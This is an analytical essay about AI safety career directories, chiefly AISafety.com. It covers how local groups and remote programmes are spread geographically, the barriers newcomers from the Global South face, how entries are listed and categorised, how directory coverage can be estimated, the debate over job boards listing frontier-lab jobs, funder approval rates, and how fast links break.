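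Such a chatbot would need a different design from Stampy's. Searching by meaning works well for finding a passage about an idea, but it is unreliable for finding every course with a deadline after 12 June. For that, the chatbot would have to filter the directory's fields for date, place and cost, then use the language model to explain the results. Gaps in the listings would also limit its answers. In May 2026, for example, a visitor who asked for courses that take less than 20 hours would have got only DeepMind's, because no other entry on the self-study page had a running time.

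## Finding a way in from far away

A newcomer in Lusaka can read the same listings as a newcomer in London but can act on far fewer of them. Most of the field's jobs and residential programmes are in a few centres, above all the San Francisco Bay Area and London. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, a forum post arguing for coworking spaces in more cities, also names Oxford and Washington. According to the post, many AI safety jobs require people to move to one of these places or heavily favour those who do.

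### What a directory can and can't supply

*On-ramps for mid-career non-Anglophone entrants to AI safety* is a useful account of trying to enter the field from outside. Its author worked for fifteen years as an editor in Russian-language media before entering the field, and now lives in the United States. The author struggled less with finding reading material than with finding people who could comment on a draft, suggest a project, explain which organisations were credible, or recommend someone to talk to.

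The author thinks this is the hardest barrier because working harder doesn't remove it. Someone with a foreign degree that employers discount can partly make up for it with a good public project, but can't make acquaintances that way. Remote conference tickets don't help much, because they include the talks, which are often the easiest part to find online anyway, but not the conversations in the corridor. The author, who eventually moved, says this is one person's experience.

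Visas are a separate problem that some people can't solve with money. TimesLIVE's *Tighter borders bar African activists from summits on poor nations* (2025) describes a 24-year-old who spent hundreds of dollars and nearly two months preparing a visa application for a meeting in Bonn, and was refused in less than 48 hours. The meeting wasn't about AI, but people travelling to AI safety conferences in Europe and the US face the same border rules. Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* warns that a lack of money and strict visa requirements could exclude African developers from global safety research networks.

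| What is missing | What a directory can supply | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| News of openings | Public courses, grants and jobs, with dates | Openings that people mention only in private chats |
| Colleagues | The nearest group, or an online one | Regular company, if the nearest group is in another country |
| Mentors | Programmes that assign them, and advisors who offer free calls | A place on the programme |
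| Referrals | Very little | A recommendation from someone who has seen the newcomer's work |
| Local employers | Jobs by location | Jobs in a city that has none |
| Visas and travel money | Which programmes cover travel, if the listing includes it | The visa, and usually the money |

These problems also make each other worse. A travel grant is no use to someone who can't take a week off, and a contact in Berkeley helps less if the job needs a work permit. The *On-ramps* post makes this point about programmes whose organisers remove a single barrier and then wonder why few people from this group turn up.

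### Where the local groups are

A local group is the most direct substitute for colleagues in a centre, and AISafety.com has a map of them. When Robertson announced the map, he hoped it would help newcomers find their nearest group, help established members meet people when travelling, and show how the groups are spread around the world.

The copy of *Communities* from 30 March 2026 has 213 listings, and 150 of them have a local presence. Ten of those are inactive, and another five, such as the campaign group PauseAI, don't belong to any one continent. This is how the other 135 are distributed, with Turkey under Asia and Moscow under Europe:

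| Continent | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 50 | 37% |
| Europe | 44 | 33% |
| Asia | 18 | 13% |
| South America | 9 | 7% |
| Oceania | 9 | 7% |
| Africa | 5 | 4% |

Australia and New Zealand have nearly twice as many groups as Africa. The five African listings are three university groups in Nigeria, a semi-active network for East Africa, and AI Safety South Africa, which has a coworking space in Cape Town. South America's nine groups are in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Ecuador. In Asia, India has four groups and Vietnam has three.

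Groups are still much more spread out than jobs. Only about ten of the 135 are in the Bay Area or London. But a nearby group isn't always open to everyone. Of the 43 groups in the United States, 39 are at universities, so a 40-year-old engineer in Indiana may find that the closest one is a student society. It's easy to write and ask whether outsiders can come.

The other 63 listings are nearly all online, and nine of those are inactive. Someone with no group nearby will probably do best with the ones where people do things together. AI Safety Global Society, for example, runs technical courses, alignment projects and social events over Slack, and the AISafety.com Reading Group discusses a paper or essay every two weeks. Six of the online groups are in Russian, including one that posts courses, fellowships and grants for people entering the field. One group is in French and one is in Spanish,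 but none describes itself as being in Arabic, Hindi or Portuguese.

### When the map is empty

The March copy lists no local group in Mexico, Central America, North Africa, South Korea, Indonesia, Pakistan or Bangladesh. Some of these places probably have no group, while others, apparently including Mexico, have groups that aren't listed.

In 2026 Apart Research, which organises short research competitions, ran a Global South AI Safety Hackathon with in-person sites in 17 cities. AI Safety México's *Running two AI safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* describes two of them, in Mérida and Guadalajara, which the group spent three months preparing. Other participants joined remotely from across the country. Three more of the host cities, Harare, Lusaka and Santa Cruz in Bolivia, are in countries with no listing in the March copy, though some groups may have started since then. A weekend event shows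 that somebody in the city was willing to organise it, but doesn't prove that the city has a standing group.

AI Safety Hub Nigeria, founded in 2025, claims a network of at least six universities, but the directory lists only three university groups in Nigeria and doesn't include the network itself.

Groups with no public presence are hard for anyone compiling a directory to find. *AISafety.community*, a 2022 post co-written by plex, launched the first version of the directory. One commenter on the post had a list of about 40 university groups, most of which had nothing online. The present team has found some such groups, since 18 of the local listings carry the note "no website", including all three Nigerian groups. The directory may be most useful for finding groups like these, since a web search wouldn't have turned them up.

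There may be people in an area that is blank on the map, so it is worth asking around. The AI Alignment Slack has channels for local groups, and Apart Research knows who organised its sites.

### Which programmes are open from home

AISafety.com's field map would be the natural place to look for programmes that don't require travel, but it is poor at answering this question. On 25 March 2026 it had 40 entries with training and education as their first category. Sorted by their names and descriptions, they come out like this:

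- Seven (17.5%) are online or have an online option.
- Five (12.5%) are in the Bay Area or London, including MATS and the summer fellowship of the Center on Long-Term Risk.
- Seven (17.5%) are in person somewhere else, such as Prague, Chicago or Cambridge. This includes the Talos Fellowship, which starts online but has a summit in Brussels.
- Twenty-one (52.5%) have descriptions that don't tie the training to a city, a university or the internet.

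The last group is so large that the other shares are only minimums. It includes SPAR, although people can join that part-time programme from anywhere, and ARENA, although it teaches in London. A newcomer in Nairobi who skimmed the map might pass over SPAR, the more useful of the two for them, and spend an evening reading about ARENA. The weekly newsletter is better for such a reader because its entries typically include the location.

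The choice among the seven online entries is also limited. Two are websites for independent study, AISafety.info and AISafety.com's own self-study directory. Leaf is for teenagers and Athena is for women. That leaves AI Safety Camp, the Future Impact Group's fellowship in AI policy and philosophy, and Apart's research sprints, plus SPAR and any other online options hidden among the 21.

Online programmes require a dependable internet connection. Brookings reports that African countries have an average of 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America, and that fewer than 13% of people in South Sudan, Burundi and the Central African Republic are online. A weekly video call with a mentor in California is hard to rely on under those conditions. I would look for programmes that record their sessions and accept late work.

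### What the regional bodies do

Regional organisations can provide the mentors and peers that a website can't. They serve quite different people, so it helps to check who each one is for before writing to it.

WhiteBox Research, a Filipino non-profit founded in August 2023, is the best documented of the groups that train beginners. It ran a free, part-time fellowship in Manila on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. WhiteBox accepted 13 of 53 applicants for the first round and trained them for two months. It told donors that ten of the 13 had gone on to three months of guided research by June 2024. Tan, one of the founders, later reported that a $93,200 grant had allowed a second round.

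Ten out of 13 is a good completion rate for a course that people fit around other commitments. We can't tell from it how many went on to work in AI safety, or whether they had to leave the Philippines to do it.

ILINA is an African-led programme that develops researchers and works on policy. In a document for applicants to its fifth round, ILINA listed seven areas of interest for its governance track, starting with African AI policymaking. Suitable projects include turning evaluation results, or data on how AI affects African countries, into recommendations for their governments. Living in Lagos or Nairobi is an advantage for this work.

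The same is true of some of the work at AI Safety Diliman, a local group in the Philippines. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026) describes a project presented at the group's demo day in May. The project used the Philippines as a case study of how countries that mostly use advanced AI rather than build it could still regulate its risks.

AI Safety Asia trains civil servants and leaders of civil society organisations and researches regional policy, so it is less suited to a typical newcomer. The Singapore AI Safety Hub offers desks, talks, hackathons and networking events, so it mostly helps people who live in Singapore or can visit. Frontier AI Safety Research (FAIR) in Argentina is a non-profit that does theoretical and empirical research, which makes it one of the few possible local employers in Latin America. RiesgosIA.org has teaching tools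 in Spanish and a list of AI safety papers updated daily.

Cape Town now has a research fellowship as well. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, AI Safety South Africa led the project with the University of Cape Town and other partners. Restrictive visas were one reason for holding it there. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal to donors, put the cost at about $20,500 per fellow, of which 46% was the stipend. The organisers then had money for six fellows and wanted 12 to 15. Programmes like this are the closest thing to a centre that many African newcomers can reach, but a dozen places a year are few for a continent of this size.

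Some regions also have networks that connect groups. Europe's is active, while the *Communities* page marks the Latin American Network for AI Safety as inactive. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports that a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI began at a summit in India in February 2026. The network is mainly for organisations, so a newcomer would probably benefit only indirectly.

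### Whether to move to a centre

Some people in the field advise newcomers to move to a centre, usually the Bay Area, as early as possible. Others think that local groups and remote programmes can take someone a long way, perhaps through a whole career.

One argument for moving is that some things are hard to learn by reading. *InkSF* was written by someone living in New York who had learned a great deal from the internet and an AI assistant, but felt unable to understand the people building AI, or what drives them, without being near them. The problem must be much worse for someone in Harare. Another argument is economic, and *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* lists it among the objections to its own proposal. People who do similar work may gain so much from being close together that drawing some of them to other cities does more harm than good, even if it helps people who can't move.

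However, the same post points out that people in the middle of a career often can't move, even if they're convinced the work matters, so the field loses them if it requires moving. The post also raises concerns about groupthink, and notes that people in Britain and the Bay Area already have different priorities, which leads to useful arguments between them. A commenter on *Say nay to the Bay as the default* is less concerned, and expects new centres to form if people start doing the work in cities they already like, which is how the commenter thinks the current ones formed.

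Most of this is opinion, but the hackathon is one of the few cases with numbers. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* is an unusually frank account of one site. The organiser, a political scientist with a full-time job, had never attended a hackathon. In six weeks he found a house to rent and recruited speakers, and 179 people applied for about 40 places. Thirty-three came on the Friday, and 25 of them handed in a report by the end of the weekend. Most had never done AI safety research. Two of the site's teams were among the six winners, and two more received honourable mentions.

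The site cost about $3,430, or $104 per participant, not counting the organiser's unpaid time or the prizes and judging that Apart provided. Of the 16 participants who answered a survey afterwards, 14 said they were trying to move into AI safety work. The organiser advises treating this result with caution, and I agree. Half of the participants didn't answer, and enthusiasm is high just after a good weekend. The group's WhatsApp chat may matter more. Entry-level opportunities are now posted there every day, which gives people in Colombia the kind of informal news that someone in Berkeley would get over lunch.

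The post's results table also contains some evidence about working remotely. The 17 host cities produced 129 of the 216 submissions, so about 40% came from elsewhere. Four of the six winning teams, including one in Cali, were from outside the host cities, as were two of the seven honourable mentions, so these teams received six of the 13 awards. The other two winners were both from Bogotá, a host city. The numbers are small and the locations are self-reported, but there is no sign that working in the same room was necessary for good work.

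People need more than one good weekend to build a career. The Bogotá organiser writes that most of Colombia's best technical people in AI safety live abroad. His strongest technical mentors could only take part online, and the technical teams told him they had needed more help in person. He also thinks the group is limited by his own time, since he does the outreach, mentoring and follow-up on nights and weekends. A group that depends on one tired volunteer may not last as long as its members need it.

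A better test would compare the home locations of people accepted by remote programmes such as SPAR and residential ones such as MATS, then follow both groups for a few years. AISafety.com's listings for these programmes don't include participants' home locations. Without that information, a newcomer can't tell whether remote programmes reach people in Dodoma and Da Nang or mostly serve people in London who prefer to stay at home.

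I think the two sides are describing different stages. The evidence from Manila and Bogotá shows that people can learn the basics, produce a first piece of research and meet collaborators without moving. It doesn't show that they can then find a job at home, and for most technical roles they probably can't yet. So I would start locally and move only after getting an offer, such as a paid fellowship or a job. Someone who moves without one pays Bay Area rent while doing the same online courses, and may not have the right to work. The case for moving early is stronger for a 22-year-old with a suitable passport, some savings and a friend to stay with.

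Having one finished project that a stranger can inspect helps before applying to a residential programme. The *On-ramps* post suggests a small, reproducible test of a model with its limitations written up, or a translation of an important safety text with notes on the concepts that don't carry over. One advantage of the translation is that people who grew up in the centres usually can't do it.

### A travel fund with nobody to run it

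The March 2026 copy of *Volunteer projects* proposes a "mobility fund" to pay for short visits, as a compromise between staying and moving. It would help people in low- and middle-income countries, who are often isolated, travel to meet core members of the AI safety community. The fund's status is "Seeking owner", so there is nothing to apply for. The same page proposes an international network modelled on the European one, but that project has no owner either.

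The fund seems worth having. For many people a single trip to a conference costs more than they can save in a year, and a few introductions there could help them more than another online course. The fund would need to choose recipients carefully, because a visit helps most when someone already has work to show and a list of people to meet, and a grant can't help an applicant whose visa is refused. Holding more events in places like Cape Town and Bogotá would reach some of those applicants.

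Until somebody takes on the fund, the main alternative is travel grants from some conferences. *On-ramps* warns that these are limited and competitive, and often easier for students to use than for career changers. Anyone who wants a grant should ask the organisers as soon as the event appears in the newsletter, because the visa application alone can take two months.

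## Deciding what to list and what to say about it

A newcomer with no local group or mentor depends heavily on a directory's listings, and therefore on the choices its compiler made before publishing them. The compiler decides which subject the directory covers, how much a project must have done to be listed, which categories to use, how to order entries, and which facts to give about each one. At AISafety.com, the two paid members of the team make these decisions. According to *About us*, anyone can propose an entry through a "Suggest listing" button on the listing pages.

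### Scope and threshold

AISafety.com focuses on preventing human extinction, which is a broader scope than that of AISafety.info, which doesn't cover people deliberately using AI to do harm. AISafety.com's field map includes work on misuse, such as Palisade Research's studies of how well AI systems can hack.

Both sites leave out most work on present harms, such as biased hiring software or wrongful arrests based on face recognition. The map has no entry for the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute or the Algorithmic Justice League, three of the best-known organisations in that area. A few entries are related, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, which works on both current harms and emerging risks. But a newcomer who mainly cares about present harms couldn't learn from the map which organisations to look up.

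A narrow scope is reasonable for a small team, since every extra subject means more entries to check. But many people use "AI safety" more broadly than the site does, so a visitor who goes straight to the map from a search engine could easily assume it covers everything the phrase can mean.

*AI Safety World* set out the entry rules for the first version of the map. An entry had to aim to reduce existential risk from AI and have at least one output towards that goal, such as a research paper. It also had to be active and likely to produce more. The maintainers could make exceptions for new projects by teams with a good record, especially training programmes, which take a long time to produce their first output and benefit from early publicity. The map usually listed individuals under their organisation, and the maintainers admitted they hadn't settled how notable an independent person had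 to be.

"At least one output" is a good test because a stranger can check it in a minute, unlike "good work". It also excludes projects that have only a website and a plan.

The present map doesn't fit these rules very well. DeepSeek's entry describes a company that builds language models and doesn't mention reducing existential risk. Metaculus is a general forecasting site, and Rethink Wellbeing runs mental health programmes for altruists. The map has a separate area for discontinued projects, but it keeps Paul Christiano's inactive blog out of that area because the archive is good. In practice, a project seems to be listed if it would be useful to somebody who works on extinction risk. This is sensible, but it makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether their own project belongs.

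Omissions may not be deliberate, so visitors can't infer much from them. When the second version of the map came out, a reader asked whether the team had left out the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism on purpose. They hadn't; Tarbell was already on the funding page, and Robertson added it to the map. A reader of an EA Forum post that counted the field's organisations was surprised not to find Good Ancestors, Pour Demain or the Centre for Future Generations. The compiler replied that they had never come across these groups.

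### Categories, order and wording

Some of the 16 categories in *Map of AI Safety v2* are kinds of work, such as empirical research, while others are formats, such as podcasts. An organisation that does several things can therefore appear in several categories. The Future of Life Institute has one entry under advocacy, another for its fellowships under funding, and a third for its podcast, so someone browsing by category may see only one of them.

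The searchable list below the map is in an odd order. In the copy of 25 March 2026, entries with a single category come before entries with several, so the Center for AI Safety is 32nd of the 34 entries under empirical research, and ILINA, the African-led research programme, is last of the 40 under training. Among the single-category entries, alphabetical order often restarts once or twice. The first run under training includes BlueDot Impact and MATS, and the last includes WhiteBox Research in the Philippines. The most likely explanation is that the team has graded entries by prominence and visitors can't see the grade. A newcomer who reads from the top will see the famous programmes first and may never reach the regional ones, which could suit them better.

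Each entry has a name, a category and a description of a sentence or two. Some descriptions include a judgement, such as the reference to Google DeepMind's "strong safety team". The OpenAI description is more useful because it contains a claim readers can check, that about half of the company's safety researchers left during 2024.

Rankings are riskier, and a dollar amount with its year would age better. The map describes the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the second largest funder in AI safety. But a bulletin about funders, posted on the EA Forum in July 2026, puts the fund's 2025 giving at $35 million, compared with $60 million for Longview Philanthropy and $400 million for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The map's team may not count Longview, which mostly advises other donors on where to give, but the bulletin's forecasts for 2026 place the fund fifth.

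### What the 312 entries are

The March copy has 312 entries. For each category, the table shows how many entries list it first and how many list it in any position.

| Category | Listed first | In any position |
|---|---|---|
| Training and education | 40 | 44 |
| Empirical research | 34 | 47 |
| Funding | 33 | 36 |
| Governance | 31 | 45 |
| Research support | 25 | 27 |
| Conceptual research | 23 | 27 |
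| Blog | 20 | 20 |
| Strategy | 19 | 29 |
| Advocacy | 16 | 23 |
| Resource | 15 | 15 |
| Career support | 12 | 15 |
| Video | 12 | 13 |
| Capabilities research | 9 | 12 |
| Newsletter | 9 | 10 |
| Forecasting | 8 | 9 |
| Podcast | 6 | 7 |

The second column adds up to more than 312 because 51 entries have more than one category. Training is the largest category if only each entry's first category is counted, but empirical research is the largest if all are counted, mostly because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several smaller groups have it as a second or third category.

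The counts are good evidence that a newcomer has dozens of training options to look through and that the field has many separate funders and policy groups. But they don't reliably indicate how many people or how much money each kind of work has, because an entry can be a person, an organization or even an article. Under conceptual research, John Wentworth, who works independently, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley each count as one entry. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the research group he runs have separate entries. The funding entries include both Coefficient Giving and an article about where the field's money comes from.

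Some organisations also have several entries. AISafety.com has six on its own map, one for the site and five for individual pages. 80,000 Hours has four, for its job board, its article on AI risk, its podcast and its video channel. The 47 entries whose first category is blog, newsletter, podcast or video make up 15% of the map, and many are produced by one person in their spare time or alongside another job.

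For the same reasons, a rise from 312 to 350 entries wouldn't show that the field had grown by 12%. The team might have found older groups it had missed, or split one entry into three. A better way to measure growth is to count one kind of entry, such as organisations with paid staff, by founding date.

### How much of the field a list covers

*About us* describes AISafety.com as "comprehensive". A directory's coverage is the share of the things meeting its own criteria that it lists. Nobody has the full list, but coverage can be estimated using a second list by a different compiler. Ecologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and checking what share of the next catch is marked.

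Suppose list A has 120 organisations, list B has 80, and 60 are on both. If being on A made an organisation no more likely to be on B, then B works as a fair sample of the field. A includes 60 of the 80 organisations in that sample, so its coverage is about 75%. If 120 organisations are 75% of the field, the whole field has 160. In general:

- coverage of A = (number on both) / (number on B) = 60/80 = 75%
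- estimated total = (number on A × number on B) / (number on both) = 120 × 80 / 60 = 160

The two lists have 140 different organisations between them, so about 20 of the estimated 160 are on neither. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 146 to 174.

Copying can cause a larger error. Suppose B's compiler first finds 50 organisations independently, and 30 of them are on A. A's coverage is then 30/50, or 60%, and the estimated total is 200. The compiler then copies another 30 organisations from A. B now has 80 entries, 60 of which are on A, so the same calculation gives 75% coverage and a total of 160. Copying has raised A's estimated coverage and lowered the estimated total by 40, although A hasn't changed.

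Lists in this field often share sources. *Interactive AI Governance Map* presents its map as building on the AI safety map and a funding spreadsheet. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* gets most of its listings from 80,000 Hours and Probably Good. Comparing either with its source would make the source look more complete than it is. Well-known organizations such as OpenAI have the same effect, because every compiler has heard of them. If the list being compared with AISafety.com includes groups that work on present harms, those groups should be removed before the calculation, or the difference in scope will make AISafety.com's coverage look worse than it is.

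The bulletin about funders allows a small test of the map's coverage. Of the 11 funders it profiles, the map lists eight as funders, or 73%. Three of the map's 33 funding entries are guides or directories, which leaves 30 funders, so the estimated total number of funders is 30 × 11 / 8, or about 41.

That is almost certainly too low, because the same team's funding page had 65 entries in May 2026. Some of the gap is there because the funding page includes incubators, which the map lists elsewhere. More of it is probably there because the bulletin concentrates on large funders that any compiler would know. The bulletin also links to AISafety.com's funding page, so the two lists may not be fully independent.

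The three funders missing from the map are the OpenAI Foundation, Lightcone Commons and BlueDot Impact's grants programme (the map lists BlueDot only for its courses). According to the bulletin, none of them gave anything in 2025. The map includes every established funder on the bulletin's list but none of the new ones. Newcomers can find recent arrivals elsewhere, for example in the site's funding newsletter.

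A second test compares the map with employers in the preview copy of *Jobs*. About 25 of the employers with posts dated between 23 February and 6 March 2026 either build frontier AI or work mainly on its risks, and the map includes 22 of them (88%). It lacks Pour Demain, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab in Paris, and Zurich AI Safety. Counting three borderline employers that the map also lacks, such as the Collective Intelligence Project, would lower the figure to 79%. Pour Demain was also one of the three organisations missing from the EA Forum count, and the map includes the other two.

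This is a good result for a small team, though it applies only to organisations with enough money to hire. Coverage of small volunteer groups is probably lower. Testing that would require a second list from someone who knows the groups in one country well.

### Jobs at companies that build frontier AI

A harder question for compilers of job boards is whether a directory for people who think AI could cause human extinction should list jobs at the companies building the most powerful systems. 80,000 Hours' answer matters a great deal because AISafety.com and other sites rely on its board. AI Safety Fundamentals has closed its own board, and its *Working on AI Safety* also sends readers to the 80,000 Hours one.

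The argument goes back some years. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* describes its author's earlier messages to 80,000 Hours staff about jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, some of which looked like lobbying or engineering support. At the time, 80,000 Hours defended listing even jobs outside safety. In February 2024, a staff member wrote that working at such a company could be the best career step for some readers.

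*80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 3 July 2024) called for removing OpenAI completely. Raemon accused the company of promising a fifth of its computing power to a safety team, providing far less, and later disbanding the team. He also criticised OpenAI's secret agreements that stopped former employees from speaking badly of it. He accepted that a few people might do useful work there, but thought they would need unusual skill and a good understanding of the company's politics, neither of which a job board can select for.

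Barnes, who manages the job board, replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety. But he saw the board as a way to help people find useful roles, not as an endorsement of employers. 80,000 Hours had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. Barnes argued that protecting OpenAI's models from theft would make the world better off even if the company were reckless.

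The two sides disagreed about how an outsider could recognise a real safety job. Raemon guessed a 60% chance that one of the listed alignment jobs was really work on making models more capable. Barnes relied more on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams. He said he might stop listing a team if it published no relevant safety research for about a year or changed its goal to focus less on safety. Anyone can check these conditions, but a misleading description could attract applicants for a year before the team failed the test.

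They also disagreed about whether a listing is an endorsement. Several commenters thought readers would take it as one despite any disclaimer, since 80,000 Hours exists to help people do good with their careers. One asked who would need the listing, because anyone able to do valuable safety work at OpenAI must already have heard of the company. This is true, but they may not know that a particular security team is hiring.

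Some evidence suggests that readers misunderstand the board. In an earlier Twitter poll with 140 votes, 55% hadn't known that it also listed jobs meant mainly to build skills and connections, and thought this was important. 80,000 Hours already had a large heading on the board that explained this. The percentage isn't reliable, because the voters were whoever saw the poll.

Commenters suggested two remedies. One was to split the board into a list of employers that 80,000 Hours is happy to support and a wider list of useful roles. The other was to keep one list, chosen on 80,000 Hours' best judgement, and be blunt about employers where necessary. The second seems better for newcomers, because they would learn both that a job exists and why people object to the employer.

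80,000 Hours kept the jobs on its job board and rewrote the accompanying notes. Its policy, in a copy from June 2026, is that a listing endorses the role and not the organisation, and doesn't imply that the organisation's other jobs are promising or that its mission is good. Barnes has also said that the board doesn't list capabilities jobs at frontier companies, or jobs that a person would have to do badly in order to do good. In August 2026 the poll's author, who had been mostly satisfied with changes made in 2023, wrote that the board was misleading again.

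The notes matter even more when another site reuses the listings. The preview copy of AISafety.com's *Jobs* has five OpenAI entries dated 20 to 27 February 2026. All are about security or catastrophic risks, which fits the 80,000 Hours policy, but none includes a comment on the employer. In June 2026 *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* listed an OpenAI job modelling catastrophic risks, at $325,000 a year, and gave its route to impact as "Direct high impact on an important cause". A reader of either site could miss 80,000 Hours' reservations about the company.

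People who disagree about OpenAI could still agree to copy the note along with the job listing. This would take a sentence or two for each of a handful of companies. Linsefors already puts a warning beside her link to the job board, so the approach is practical.

### Whether to show approval rates

The second dispute is about funders' approval rates. When Robertson announced a schedule for checking AISafety.com's listings, a LessWrong reader asked him to add the share of applications each funder had approved in the past year. The reader thought this would help people who were considering research but worried they might not get a grant.

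Robertson recorded the suggestion but wondered whether lower rates than people expected would discourage them. The reader replied that they had met many people, often software engineers with financial responsibilities, who wanted to contribute but didn't feel safe leaving a job without some idea of their chances. The reader hadn't met anyone overconfident about getting funded, but admitted that their acquaintances might not be typical.

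The reader has the better argument. If the rate is 5%, an engineer with a mortgage should know this before resigning, even if it is discouraging. People who think the rate is 1% may apply once they see it is 15%. But Robertson's worry does apply to readers who mistake the average for their own chance. A fund with vague criteria attracts many unsuitable applications, so its rate can look hopeless to someone who would be a strong candidate.

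The July bulletin solves part of the problem. It doesn't give approval rates, because it has no figures for applications, but for four funders it gives both the amount they gave in 2025 and the number of grants. Dividing one by the other gives an average grant:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1.8 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | $393,000 |
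| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $26,000 |

Many of these amounts are the compiler's best guesses from public information. They are still useful to a newcomer who wants $20,000 for three months of research, because only Manifund's average is anywhere near that. Two other funders in the bulletin also support individuals. The Long-Term Future Fund gives grants of $5,000 to $200,000, and BlueDot gives fast grants for new projects. Together with Manifund, they handle roughly $13 million a year, while Coefficient Giving alone expects to give $1 billion in 2026. A newcomer's chances of getting funded may therefore not have risen in line with the record sums in AI safety.

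An approval rate would be least useful for the largest funder, Coefficient Giving. It usually finds its grants through its own research, so a rate for applications would leave out most of its money. Applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund may more urgently need to know, as the bulletin also reports, that the fund is in transition and payments may be late.

Making this request of all 65 funders would mean 65 enquiries a year, and some funders won't answer. The team could begin with the few that accept applications from individuals. Ideally, it would publish the number of applications and grants with the dates they cover, and count first-time applicants separately where a funder is willing. Manifund would be the easiest place to start because its proposals are public, so a volunteer could count how many got money without asking anyone.

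## Keeping listings correct

An approval rate would be one more fact for AISafety.com to keep up to date, and the site already has many. Any link or description in the map's 312 entries can become wrong without anyone telling the team.

### Four ways a listing goes wrong

- The link is dead. The page or the whole website has gone, and the visitor gets an error message. This is link rot.
- The link redirects to something else. Someone who clicks on a fellowship may land on the homepage of the university that used to host it.
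- The link works, but the page or the organisation behind it has changed. This is content drift. AISafety.info's old description of MATS is an example.
- The status is out of date, as when a listing still has "applications open" beside a fund that closed last week.

An automatic link checker requests every address on a list and reads the status code that each server sends back. A 404 means the server can't find the page, and a 200 means the request succeeded. The checker catches most dead links. It can also record redirects, but a person usually has to decide whether the new address is a problem. According to Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), 32% of the links on news sites led to a different address, while only 5% were dead. A checker that reported every redirect would mostly report pages that had moved.

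Link checkers miss content drift and outdated statuses because the page still loads normally. *SemLink* (2026) proposes a checker that also compares the meaning of the text around a link with that of the linked page. This could catch a link that now leads to advertising, but it is much less likely to detect that a fellowship has gone from three months to two, since the page would still be about the same fellowship.

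A simple checker that relies on status codes could miss even deleted pages, because some websites return a 200, the code for success, for addresses that don't exist. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) requested made-up addresses on about 1,500 websites, and 13.1% of the sites that answered returned a 200.

Link checkers can also raise false alarms, because many sites block automated visitors. When Zhang requested real pages, 21.5% returned a code for a refused request, but an automated browser got a success code (200) from 43.5% of those. If the map's links behaved like Zhang's sample, a checker that treated refusals as dead links would flag about 67 of the 312 entries, many of which would open normally for a person.

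Zhang combined three simple extra tests: how much text the page has, whether it resembles the site's response to a made-up address, and whether the link redirects to the homepage. Together they caught 86% of the responses with no usable content (79% if only real pages count) and wrongly flagged about 5% of the good ones.

### How fast links die

Pew's study is the best known measurement of how many pages disappear from the web at large. The researchers took a random sample of just under a million pages saved between 2013 and 2023 by Common Crawl, a service that regularly copies large parts of the web. In October 2023 they checked which pages still existed. A quarter of the whole sample was gone, as were 38% of the pages saved in 2013. These figures are conservative because the researchers counted a page as gone only if the server returned one of nine error codes, so a page whose owner had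 replaced it with something else still counted as existing.

Newer studies mostly report large losses. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) describes a study of 27.3 million addresses first saved between 1996 and 2021. About 65% were dead by 2023, and most of those had died within their first few years. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) used 15 crawls of German university websites between 2013 and 2021 and estimated that about 27% of addresses disappeared each year.

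Two older estimates of how long web pages last are far apart. Koehler found that half of a random set of pages had gone after about two years, as summarised in *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* (2009). *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine* estimated that half of the pages linked from that journal's articles would be gone after ten years.

Yearly rates make these results easier to compare. If pages disappear at a constant rate *r*, the share gone after *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*), so *r* = −ln(1 − share gone) / *t*.

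| Pages | Loss | Implied *r* per year |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages from 2013 (Pew) | 38% after ten years | 0.05 |
| Links in *D-Lib Magazine* | Half after ten years | 0.07 |
| General web pages from 2021 (Pew) | About 20% after two years | 0.11 |
| German university websites | 27% after one year | 0.31 |
| Random web pages (Koehler) | Half after about two years | 0.35 |

The highest rate is seven times the lowest, partly because the studies cover different kinds of page. The two Pew rows also suggest that the rate falls as pages age, with many disappearing early and the rest lasting longer.

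Nobody seems to have published a measurement of link rot in an AI safety directory. The rate could be lower than these figures because directories mostly link to homepages. In Pew's sample, 25% of pages were missing, but only 9% were missing because the whole site had gone. The other 16% were single pages missing from sites that still worked. But many AI safety projects are young and depend on one or two grants, which might push the rate up.

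Content drift is harder to measure. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) cites one study in which more than 75% of the web pages cited by scholars had since changed, and another, on theses, in which about half had. Most such changes wouldn't matter to a directory. If a local group posts photographs from its last meeting on its page, for example, the listing is still correct.

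### AISafety.com's schedule

In January 2025 Robertson published the site's schedule of regular checks, which he described as a minimum:

| Page | Scheduled checks |
|---|---|
| Events and training | Twice a week, look for new events and programmes. Every two weeks, add newly announced dates and check for changed deadlines |
| Funding | Every two weeks, check whether funders are open or closed. Every three months, a general sweep |
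| Map | Every month, check for broken links. Every three months, a general sweep |
| Self-study | Every three months, a general sweep |
| Communities | Every three months, a general sweep. Possibly every six months, ask organisers for an update |
| Volunteer projects | Every three months, a general sweep. Every six months, ask the owners of active projects for an update |
| Advisors | Every three months, a general sweep |
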